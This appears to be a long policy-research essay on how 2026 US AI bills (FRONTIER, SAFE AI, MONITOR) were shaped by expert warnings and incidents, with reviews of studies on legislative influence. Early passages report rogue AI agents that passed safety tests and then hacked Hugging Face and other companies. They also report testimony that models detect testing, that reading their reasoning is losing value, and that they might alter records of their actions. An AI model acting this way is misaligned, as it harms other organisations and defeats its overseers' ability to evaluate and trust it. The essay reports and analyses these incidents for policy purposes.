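A week later Sanders unveiled the bill. He now wanted a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence as well as the permanent ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The October 2025 superintelligence statement, which Hinton signed, had instead left room to lift such a ban.

Daniel Kokotajlo testified publicly on 30 September to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which Hawley chaired. Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI for OpenAI, and resigned partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), and guessed that there was about a 50% chance of AI research being automated by the end of 2028. He said that each company might then have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the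 one that attacked Hugging Face, and that people would depend on the AI systems to explain their own actions.

He gave three reasons why people might not notice the next failure:

- AI systems increasingly know when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about how they will behave elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading the text it writes while working through a problem, but this method is becoming less useful.
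- The systems are becoming better than people at hacking, so they might succeed in altering the records of what they had done.

The breach made these arguments more concrete by giving senators a real example of a model that passed its tests and then misbehaved. Kokotajlo said the agents involved had gone through some safety training and had reasonable scores on tests of whether they would follow people's intentions.

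Kokotajlo wanted much more openness about such incidents. He said there had been several, including one that had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. Yet OpenAI had let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate only one of them and had given it six days on site. He compared this to inviting an inspector to Jurassic Park to look into one death without allowing questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

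He also asked the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested that this share could be cut to, for example, 10%, with the rest going to safety research and customers. He thought the change would also show whether the executives meant what they had said on 12 September, because progress towards automated research would visibly slow.

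### What FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR would require

Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms and take over in January 2027. In the weeks after the election, legislators published stronger proposals than those in the Senate draft.

Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's name on it, though she said the two were still talking.

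All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who would do the testing and what a developer would have to prove.

| | Revised FRONTIER | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
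| What developers must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Safety standards set by the government | A regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release |
| Limits on the speed of development | No | Yes, if the regulator imposes them | No |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Position in early December | Revised by Trahan, with no Republican formally supporting it | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor | Introduced by a Democrat in the Senate |

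Suppose a company finishes a model that can break into most computer networks. Under MONITOR, the company could not release it until the regulator approved it. Under SAFE AI, government staff would already have been testing the model, even for use inside the company, and the commerce secretary could stop its release if the danger seemed unacceptable. Under FRONTIER, an independent organisation would evaluate the model, and the government could then intervene.

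SAFE AI also goes further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies, which would apply to a breach like the one at Hugging Face. It would also let CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, limit how fast a company increased its models' abilities or "inputs to the development of frontier models", such as computing power. CAISI could require meaningful human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

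MONITOR comes closest to the licensing that Altman requested in 2023, but it probably draws more directly on the Trump administration's own conduct. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's nominally voluntary reviews and its export controls on Anthropic's models amount to licensing without a law. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise this approach.

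None of the three bills had passed either chamber by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs under Democratic leadership. A Democratic majority would still need some Republican votes to pass them in the Senate, and Trump could veto them.

### Reasons legislators gave

| Legislators | What they were promoting | Reasons they gave |
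|---|---|---|
| Trahan | The June forerunner of FRONTIER | Mythos's hacking abilities |
| Obernolte | FRONTIER, in July | Rapid progress in AI, catastrophic risk, American leadership |
| Sanders | A ban on superintelligence | Company leaders' admissions and the Hugging Face attack |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | A vote on S. 2938, their 2025 testing bill | Groups of rogue agents hacking websites and systems |
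| Schiff | Legislation in general, in September | Experts' and executives' warnings, and rogue agents |
| Jacobs | SAFE AI | Models that escaped from tests and hacked other companies |
| Beyer | SAFE AI | Recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts" |
| Maloy | SAFE AI | Companies should show that they have done their homework |

The reasons for SAFE AI come from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Schiff, who appears in the table, is not the researcher of the same name who studied federal strategy documents. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator wrote that Congress must heed the experts and executives, but also that he had been hearing about the existential threat for years.

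Everyone in the table cited incidents. Sanders, Schiff and Beyer also cited warnings, while Jacobs, Hawley and Blumenthal cited only incidents. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Politicians may find incidents easier to cite than experts, since opponents can dismiss an expert's forecast but not a confirmed breach. Even so, the statements suggest that the breach persuaded people who were still undecided after years of testimony, or at least gave them evidence to persuade others.

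FRONTIER's forerunner, the two July bills and Sanders's announcement all came before Coxon's resignation, so the September warnings can't have caused them. The warnings did revive interest in them. Solender reports that Lieu began promoting the kill-switch bill again, that Obernolte and Trahan championed FRONTIER, and that new bipartisan efforts appeared within a week. Kingdon's account would predict this response when a problem suddenly becomes urgent and proposals are already available.

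The wording of the bills suggests different influences at different times. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the chance that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. California's SB 53 defines it in almost the same words. The drafters probably took the definition from the state law, so any influence technologists had on it was indirect, through the people who shaped that law.

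The SAFE AI draft is better evidence that the September warnings influenced legislators. Amodei had called for limits on the rate of AI progress and for evaluators inside companies, and Kokotajlo wanted to limit the computing power spent on automating research. The draft contains versions of all three ideas. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside companies. The match isn't conclusive, because American regulators already station inspectors at nuclear power plants and large banks, and the sponsors were consulting many experts. But limits on how fast AI improves are unusual in a bill, and technologists had publicly asked for them two months earlier.

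The text also went further than at least one company wanted. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than before. Legislators seem to have taken more from Amodei's public warning than from his company's draft, since following Anthropic's lobbyists would have produced a bill closer to that draft.

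Comparing legislatures can't cleanly separate the effect of the breach from that of the warnings, because both made news everywhere. Britain allows a partial comparison, because the Commons committee that asked for legislation in November opened its report with incidents rather than a famous technologist's warning. But ControlAI had also been briefing British MPs for two years.

The election is a strong rival explanation for how tough the bills were. Democrats had demanded tougher rules throughout the campaign, and after winning they had less need for a draft that Cruz would support. The election explains well why preemption was dropped, because Democrats had wanted to let states go further and Obernolte, who wanted national uniformity, was no longer on the revised bill. It explains the limits on development less well, because Democrats could have written a tough bill on testing and liability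 without those limits.

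## What experiments and statistical studies show about influence on legislators

In 2026 a security breach, an election and several famous warnings happened within a few months of each other, so nobody can fully separate their effects on Congress. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives a message. Other researchers look for patterns across thousands of hearings or millions of social media posts. Most of these researchers studied ordinary senders and witnesses rather than famous technologists, but their results help show which explanations of the history are plausible.

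### Stories and facts sent by email

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on American state legislators. They worked with an AI think tank to email three kinds of content to more than 7,300 legislative offices (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*).

| Content | What the office received | Engagement compared with the background email |
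|---|---|---|
| Story | An account of a particular case or development | 34% higher |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI | 28% higher |
| Background | A description of the think tank | – |

The experiment also varied the topic of the emails, with some emphasising technological competition and others ethics. Three kinds of content and two topics made six emails. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about growing competition between the United States and China, and another about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested because of a false face-recognition match.

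The researchers sent each office one of the six emails at random, so a legislator who already cared about AI was as likely to get the background email as a story. With thousands of offices, differences in prior interest largely cancel out between groups, so if one group responded more, the email was almost certainly the reason. The researchers counted clicks on links to further material, and tracked who registered for and attended a webinar on AI.

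The percentages in the table are relative. If 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, about 134 in every 1,000 would have responded to an email telling a story. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories and expert information worked equally well. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition among legislators of both parties.

That last result is evidence against the idea that Congress passed so little on bias because legislators weren't interested, since state legislators were as willing to read about a wrongful arrest as about China. But legislators risk almost nothing by reading about a problem, while they make enemies by proposing a bill to restrict police or companies.

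The experiment can't show whether fame matters, because the sender was always the same think tank and no celebrity was involved. The researchers did not measure votes or bills, and a click may have come from an assistant rather than the legislator. They also did not test a warning about catastrophe. In 2021, technologists who feared one had no real case like Williams's arrest to describe. If stories work as well on members of Congress, this may be one reason so many of them cited the Hugging Face breach in 2026.

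Full-time legislatures with many staff responded more than those that meet for only a month or so a year. Legislators in states without AI laws also responded more than those in states that already had them. Schiff and Schiff noted that the legislators with the least access to information may be the hardest to reach.

### Does Congress follow public discussion?

Researchers who study public opinion cannot randomly assign it, so they often rely on the order of events. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared three sets of texts from 2017 to 2019: 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify texts about innovation, ethics or competition with other countries.

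One of the methods, vector autoregression, predicts each group's activity this week from the recent activity of all the groups. The public "leads" Congress if Congress's posts can be predicted better from both groups' past posts than from Congress's alone.

Here is an invented example with two groups and one week of history. Suppose a researcher estimates that:

Congress's posts this week = 1 + (0.5 × Congress's posts last week) + (0.1 × thousands of public posts last week)

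If the public posts 20,000 times a week, Congress settles at 6 posts (1 + 3 + 2). Suppose the public then posts 30,000 times in one week and returns to 20,000 the next.

| Week | Public posts | Congress's posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 6 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1 + 3.5 + 2 = 6.5 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1 + 3.25 + 2 = 6.25 |

Congress's posts keep falling back towards 6, and the burst adds 2 posts in total. If the researcher had estimated 0 instead of 0.1, the burst would have added none. To test whether Congress leads the public instead, the researcher uses a second equation that predicts the public's posts.

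Schiff analyzed three groups using two weeks of history. The public led Congress on AI in general, and its posts accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention. Congress did not noticeably lead the public. When Schiff separated the subjects, the public led Congress on innovation but not on ethics or competition.

A simpler model, which compared posts in the same week, showed a similar pattern. The table shows how much more Congress posted when public posts rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually varied. The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed.

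| Subject | Increase in Congress's posts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Even the largest of these effects amounts to only about 1.5 extra posts a week from all of Congress. Members posted about the ethics of AI only about twice a week, so Schiff may have had too little data to detect a modest public influence on those posts.

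The members and the public may also have been reacting to the same events, which the models did not include. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical of the public. That might explain why Schiff's result differs from earlier research on 100 topics, in which the general public did not lead Congress but more attentive groups had a modest influence. Similarly, CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary from a New York University research centre, reports that state legislators respond most to politically engaged partisans in their own states.

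Although the public did not lead Congress on ethics, members' interest in it grew quickly. Ethics came up in almost none of their posts about AI at the start of 2017 but in about half by the end of 2019, while its share of the public's posts rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the public must have drawn members' attention to ethics. Buolamwini and other researchers are plausible candidates, because *Gender Shades* and the first facial recognition hearings of 2019 fall within these years. But so does the ACLU's campaign, and Schiff did not measure the influence of particular researchers or groups.

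Schiff found that discussion of ethics in the federal strategy documents did not necessarily lead to proposals. One possible reason is that agencies interpreted broad ethical aims through their usual rules and methods. The documents also contained repeated calls for public participation, yet most of their concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government. This would have favoured technologists such as the members of Schmidt's commission over people who had experienced biased software.

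Schiff chose AI as a demanding test because calls for ethics and public involvement were unusually common there. If technology policy were really changing in that direction, the change should have appeared in AI. But the documents contain only what federal officials wrote or selected, so they can't show whose arguments persuaded the officials or what members of Congress thought.

### Whom committees invite, and when they want expertise

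*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of congressional witnesses. It covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, and sorts the witnesses into 18 types by employer or organisation. Government officials made up about 25% of witnesses, corporations 9%, think tanks and universities together 8%, and labour unions about 2%.

To find out which witnesses gave "analytical" information, the researchers counted words associated with reasoning and the search for information in House transcripts from 1997 onwards. Among witnesses, officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap was fairly small. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use about 32 more of them than a private citizen. The measure is also crude, because a witness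 can use analytical words to say something false.

Committees called relatively more officials, researchers and companies before they had a bill, and relatively more unions, trade associations and membership groups once they had one. Ban and colleagues argue that committees first want to understand a problem and later want to know who will support or oppose their solution. Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Altman, Bengio and Russell before it had published a framework, so the three testified when committees tend to look for expertise.

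Party politics and staffing also affect who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of officials among House witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by about 2. In 1995 the new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science, and cut committee staff. In the two House committees that had relied most on the office, the share of researchers among witnesses then fell by at least 24% relative to other committees. The sample is small, but the result suggests that committees need their own experts to find good outside experts.

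Ban and colleagues did not measure whether testimony changed bills, but they cite earlier research, including work by Paul Burstein, which found that information from hearings affected what bills contained. So hearings can change bills, but the figures on invitations can't be used to calculate how often they do.

Comparing bills from committees with and without famous witnesses would not show how the witnesses affected the bills, because legislators choose witnesses who suit their political and legislative goals, as Ban, Park and You (2025) explain in *How Congress Gathers Information*.

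More recent research suggests that scientists are most likely to testify when a subject is new. Dye, in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, studied hearings from 1969 to 2021 and identified 22,747 appearances by researchers at research-intensive universities. To measure how new a subject was, Dye compared the official summary of each hearing with summaries of earlier hearings in the same policy area. The summary of the first hearing on cryptocurrency, for example, would have contained words that appeared in no earlier summary of a finance hearing.

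Academics made up a larger share of witnesses when the subject was unfamiliar, while think tanks and government agencies made up a smaller share. In the model with the most controls, academics' share was roughly six percentage points higher for a fairly unfamiliar subject than for a fairly familiar one. Dye argues that academics can earn promotion by studying problems that politicians have not noticed yet, whereas other experts wait until somebody wants their advice. AI roughly fits this pattern. Bengio and Russell testified in 2023, when powerful chatbots were new to senators, and by 2025 the House was hearing from a defence think tank and an advocacy group. However, a few hearings cannot confirm the pattern, and company executives testified in both years.

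In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You examined how members questioned witnesses from universities and think tanks between 1997 and 2018. Members of both parties grandstanded (made political points instead of seeking information) more with these witnesses, especially on subjects that divided the parties. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the substance, particularly when the witness came from a university. If this pattern holds for AI, scientists will find it harder to inform Congress as the subject becomes more partisan.

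### Celebrity witnesses

The comedian Seth Rogen testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2014 about a family member with Alzheimer's disease, and afterwards complained on Twitter that only two senators had been there. Atkinson and DeWitt (2017), in *Snubbing Seth Rogen*, examined attendance at hearings over 20 years and found that celebrity witnesses had little effect on how many members came.

Turnout for famous AI witnesses in 2023 was uneven, which fits this finding. Far more senators attended the first AI Insight Forum than the hearings, but the Senate majority leader had organised the forum and may have drawn them as much as Musk and Zuckerberg did.

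Members' attendance may be the wrong measure of a hearing's influence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seth Rogen congressional testimony* argued that the real audience was the committee's staff, who draft bills and write memos advising members how to vote. Celebrities also testify to reach voters through the press.

The evidence that celebrity witnesses attract press coverage is weak. Strine's *Stars on Capitol Hill* examined celebrity appearances from 1973 to 1999 and found no significant difference in *New York Times* coverage between committees that hosted celebrities and those that did not. Celebrities appeared more often before "prestige" committees, and chairs with views far from their colleagues' were more likely to invite them. In one hearing that Strine examined closely, members treated the celebrities better than the other witnesses. Members may be polite to a famous person without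 changing their minds, and a single hearing can't show how common such treatment is.

Testifying may not make a claim more convincing to the public either. Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, ran a series of survey experiments, including one with 514 Americans in 2005 and 2006. Participants read or heard claims, such as that private Social Security accounts would earn higher returns. Some were told that a claim came from a press release, and others that it came from testimony to Congress. Describing a claim as testimony rarely changed what people believed. Legislators could respond differently, since they can question the witness.

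Technologists also differ from most celebrities who testify. Rogen could describe what Alzheimer's does to a family but was not an authority on the disease. Hinton is famous because of his work on neural networks, and Altman controls a company that legislators want to regulate. Research on actors gives a reason to doubt that fame alone influences Congress, but it can't show how much influence a famous person has when they also have expertise or power.

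### What legislators told pollsters

Surveys that repeated the same questions could show whether legislators' views changed after famous warnings, but the existing surveys of legislators on AI are too small and irregular to do so. Jacobson and colleagues published a survey of state legislators in 2026 but conducted it before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what legislators think now.

In a more recent poll, 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered anonymous questions on 2 March 2026. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported that most of them used AI in their own work. Only 10% (about four people) saw AI mainly in terms of job losses, and 3% (about one person) thought people should avoid it. These answers show little alarm ten months after Amodei's forecast about office jobs, although a legislator could worry about job losses without seeing AI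 mainly in those terms.

Ohio's legislators disagreed more about who should regulate AI.

| Preferred regulator | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 73% | 28% |
| State government | 7% | 40% |
| Undecided | 20% | 24% |
| Nobody | – | 8% |

The published results included no figure for catastrophic risk. Pollsters also asked their questions four months before news of the Hugging Face breach, so the poll could not measure how legislators reacted to the breach or to the warnings that followed.

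### What a direct test would require

A direct test would keep the warning the same and change only the person giving it. If Hinton agreed to take part, researchers could randomly divide legislators into three groups, offering the first a briefing from Hinton, the second the same briefing from a little-known professor with similar expertise, and the third no briefing until the study ended. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of Hinton's name and presence, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the warning from a little-known expert.

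Researchers would have to compare everyone who received an invitation, including those who declined it. Otherwise, Hinton's group might look more persuaded only because his name attracted different people. ControlAI's figure for politicians who signed its statement after a meeting leaves out those who declined to meet. A campaign that contacts hundreds of legislators could run a proper test fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which speaker to offer each one.

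Researchers would need to measure more than clicks or signatures. They could record which risks legislators mentioned in speeches and questions over the following year, which bills the legislators sponsored and how they voted. Researchers should also ask about bias and jobs, because a briefing on extinction might draw attention away from those issues.

Such a test would need a lot of legislators. If 5% of them would sponsor an AI safety bill after hearing from the professor and 7% after hearing from Hinton, researchers would need about 2,200 legislators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The United States has roughly 7,400 state legislators, enough for three such groups if almost all were included. If researchers instead split the 535 voting members of Congress into two groups, Hinton would have to raise the rate from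 5% to about 12% for them to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

Legislators also talk to each other. A senator who heard Hinton might repeat the warning to a colleague in the professor's group, which would make the two speakers' effects look more similar than they were. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole chambers instead of individuals, but the states have only 99 chambers, so the estimate would be much less precise.

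Even a successful trial would measure only private persuasion. When Hinton gives a public warning, legislators in every group of the trial can read about it, their constituents may call them, and party leaders may schedule a vote. Researchers can't withhold such a warning from half the country to see what would have happened without it.

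## Did warnings of catastrophe crowd out bias and jobs?

On 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter became news, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, and they disliked how it used the paper. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real from synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

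*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argued that the harms of AI come from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It called on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Others repeated the objection after the extinction statement that May. *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, in Popular Science, quoted Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, as saying that hypothetical risks distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Bender and Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health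 care deserved the attention instead.

AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* made a slightly different complaint, that the pause letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs but misdescribed both. If that is right, legislators could spend plenty of time on jobs and still worry about the wrong problem.

### What crowding out requires

Warnings of catastrophe could crowd out bias and jobs only if legislators have a roughly fixed amount of time for AI, the warnings lead them to spend more of it on catastrophe, and that time comes from bias and jobs rather than from another topic, such as chip exports.

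The first condition is plausible because a committee can hold only so many hearings and a newspaper has only one front page. Baumgartner and Jones built their theory on the scarcity of attention. But legislators also weigh AI against every other subject. A frightening letter could lead a committee to hold a hearing on AI instead of shipping, and senators could then use that hearing to ask about jobs.

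*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's existential-risk centre, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the two concerns are incompatible, but it doesn't show whether busy legislators attend to both.

At the July 2023 Senate hearing, for example, both catastrophe and job loss got attention. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal described the dangers as "not just extinction, but loss of jobs" (Tech Policy Press, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*). Hawley listed his priorities as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security" (*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*). Both senators brought up jobs themselves, although the witnesses they had invited, Amodei, Bengio and Russell, talked mostly about catastrophe.

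### What frightening headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first and third included only Americans, and half the participants in the second were British.

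Researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. A positive number means that people who read them gave higher ratings.

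| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible. Of the other results, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis. Only the drop of 0.42 supports that hypothesis, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

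Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. So the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make the public forget about bias.

The experiments are weaker evidence about legislators. A participant could rate every risk highly, but a committee chair with one free morning has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Five headlines are also much less exposure than three years of news.

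### Risk in the Swedish press

Warnings of catastrophe could also have crowded out bias and jobs by drawing press attention away from them. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Their search found 318 articles, but only 74 remained after they excluded those that mentioned AI only in passing.

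Three Swedish-speaking academics read these articles and sorted them by central argument. They counted an article as short-term if it concerned a concrete problem, such as racial bias in police software, and as long-term if it concerned hypothetical or existential threats. They found 31 short-term articles, 11 long-term ones and 32 with no central argument about risk.

Articles of all three kinds became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risk increased the most. If warnings of catastrophe had crowded out short-term risks, the opposite should have happened, at least in the months immediately after the pause letter. Academics wrote most of the long-term articles, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Politicians wrote none of the long-term articles and only three of the short-term ones.

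The sample is tiny, and Sweden may be unusual. Max Tegmark, who helped start the pause letter, is Swedish and sometimes appears in the national media as an expert, so one might have expected extinction to get more attention there than elsewhere. The researchers also couldn't observe how many articles about bias newspapers would have published without the pause letter.

### Which risk is a bill about?

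Counting bills is harder than counting op-eds because a bill often covers several risks. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill, for example, is mainly about loss of control and weapons, but it also lists harm to civil liberties and the job market. A researcher who gives each bill one label would file it under catastrophe, while one who allows several would also count it as a bill about jobs.

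American Action Forum, a think tank, uses the first method in its tracker of federal bills, which sorts them into five categories by purpose. It files Ted Cruz's bill on children's use of chatbots under "Mitigating Harms", a category that could also include a bill on bias or bioweapons.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the second. They examined 684 federal documents, proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model scored each document on its coverage of 24 risks. A document got a middling score for briefly mentioning a risk and the top score for setting out clear measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more. The document had to address the risk itself, so a bill that merely set up an AI office didn't count as covering failures of governance.

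| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

(The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.)

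More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, but nearly as many contain detailed measures on discrimination as on dangerous capabilities. Jobs get much less coverage than either. The risk that AI will pursue its own goals, which is closest to what Bengio and Hinton warned about, appears in about as few documents as job quality. Weak security in AI systems is the most common risk, appearing in 332 documents.

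These totals combine six years, so they don't show whether bias received less attention after 2023. They do suggest that jobs had less attention to lose than people might think.

The number of AI laws also depends on what is counted as one law. Narayanan and Rathinam (2025), in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, examined 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them parts of annual defence acts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts only 25 from 2016 to 2025, because it treats a large act with many AI provisions as one law. Both numbers are right, but the larger one makes Congress look more preoccupied with security, because the defence provisions mostly apply to national security.

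### Has the total grown?

By almost any count, legislators give AI far more attention than they did in 2015, and the growth began before the famous warnings of 2023. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found 173 pieces of legislation that dealt with or mentioned AI in the 2019–2020 Congress. Mentions of AI in legislation and in reports by committees and congressional researchers had more than tripled since the previous Congress.

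State legislators enacted one AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition gives 150 for 2025. Trackers disagree about the numbers, and Virginia Commonwealth University counted only 142 laws from 2019 to 2024, out of nearly 900 bills. States considered more than 1,000 bills in 2025 alone, according to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (2026).

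None of these totals is broken down by risk and year. The best series that isolates one risk comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave*, for which Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US House. They used keywords to find speeches about AI, then used an AI model to identify those that connected AI to work.

AI speeches rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the figures gives the number of speeches about AI and work:

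- In 2023, 1.06% × 18.0% is about 19 in every 10,000 speeches.
- In 2026, 1.70% × 33.8% is about 57 in every 10,000.

Talk of catastrophe did not stop members from talking about work. Speeches about AI and work tripled, while other speeches about AI rose from about 87 to 113 in every 10,000.

But much of that talk was optimistic. Chueri and Törnberg found that American speeches strongly tended to present AI as an opportunity for workers and employers. Across all the parliaments, 55.2% of the responses members proposed involved investment or faster adoption, and only 2.3% involved compensating people who lost out. Someone worried about unemployment might reasonably feel that parliaments were discussing AI's effect on jobs without addressing job losses.

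The titles of congressional hearings give a similar impression. *Hearings*, an online list with partial coverage, includes 25 hearings from May 2025 to April 2026 whose titles are clearly about AI. By a rough tally, five of these titles are about work, five about China or winning an AI race, two about chatbots and one about biosecurity. None is about bias. Most of the titles about work, such as "Adopting AI at Work", stress training or adoption.

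Titles can mislead, because members may ask about whatever they like. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that at the House roundtable on 16 April 2026, one congressman asked about AI-generated pornography and another worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots before the discussion turned to humanity's survival. Few members seem to have been preoccupied with the most advanced AI. *What Washington says about AGI*, which used an AI model to score members' statements, found that roughly 20 took artificial general intelligence seriously.

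### How the baseline year changes the answer

Stanford HAI also counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. It groups witnesses by subject only for the whole period, in which 74 addressed national security and 113 addressed AI governance in general. In the House, 20 addressed users' risks and rights, and 15 addressed education and the workforce.

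We have no yearly figures for bias, so we can only consider a hypothetical case in which the share of witnesses who talked about bias fell by two-thirds between the baseline year and 2025.

| Baseline year | All AI witnesses by 2025 | Witnesses on bias by 2025, under the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20 times as many | Nearly 7 times as many |
| 2022 | Nearly 6 times as many | Nearly twice as many |
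| 2023 | 22% fewer | 74% fewer |

Bias's share could fall by the same amount whether Congress heard much more about bias or much less. Critics can more easily argue that the warnings crowded out bias if they start the comparison in 2023 rather than 2022, the year defenders of the warnings will prefer.

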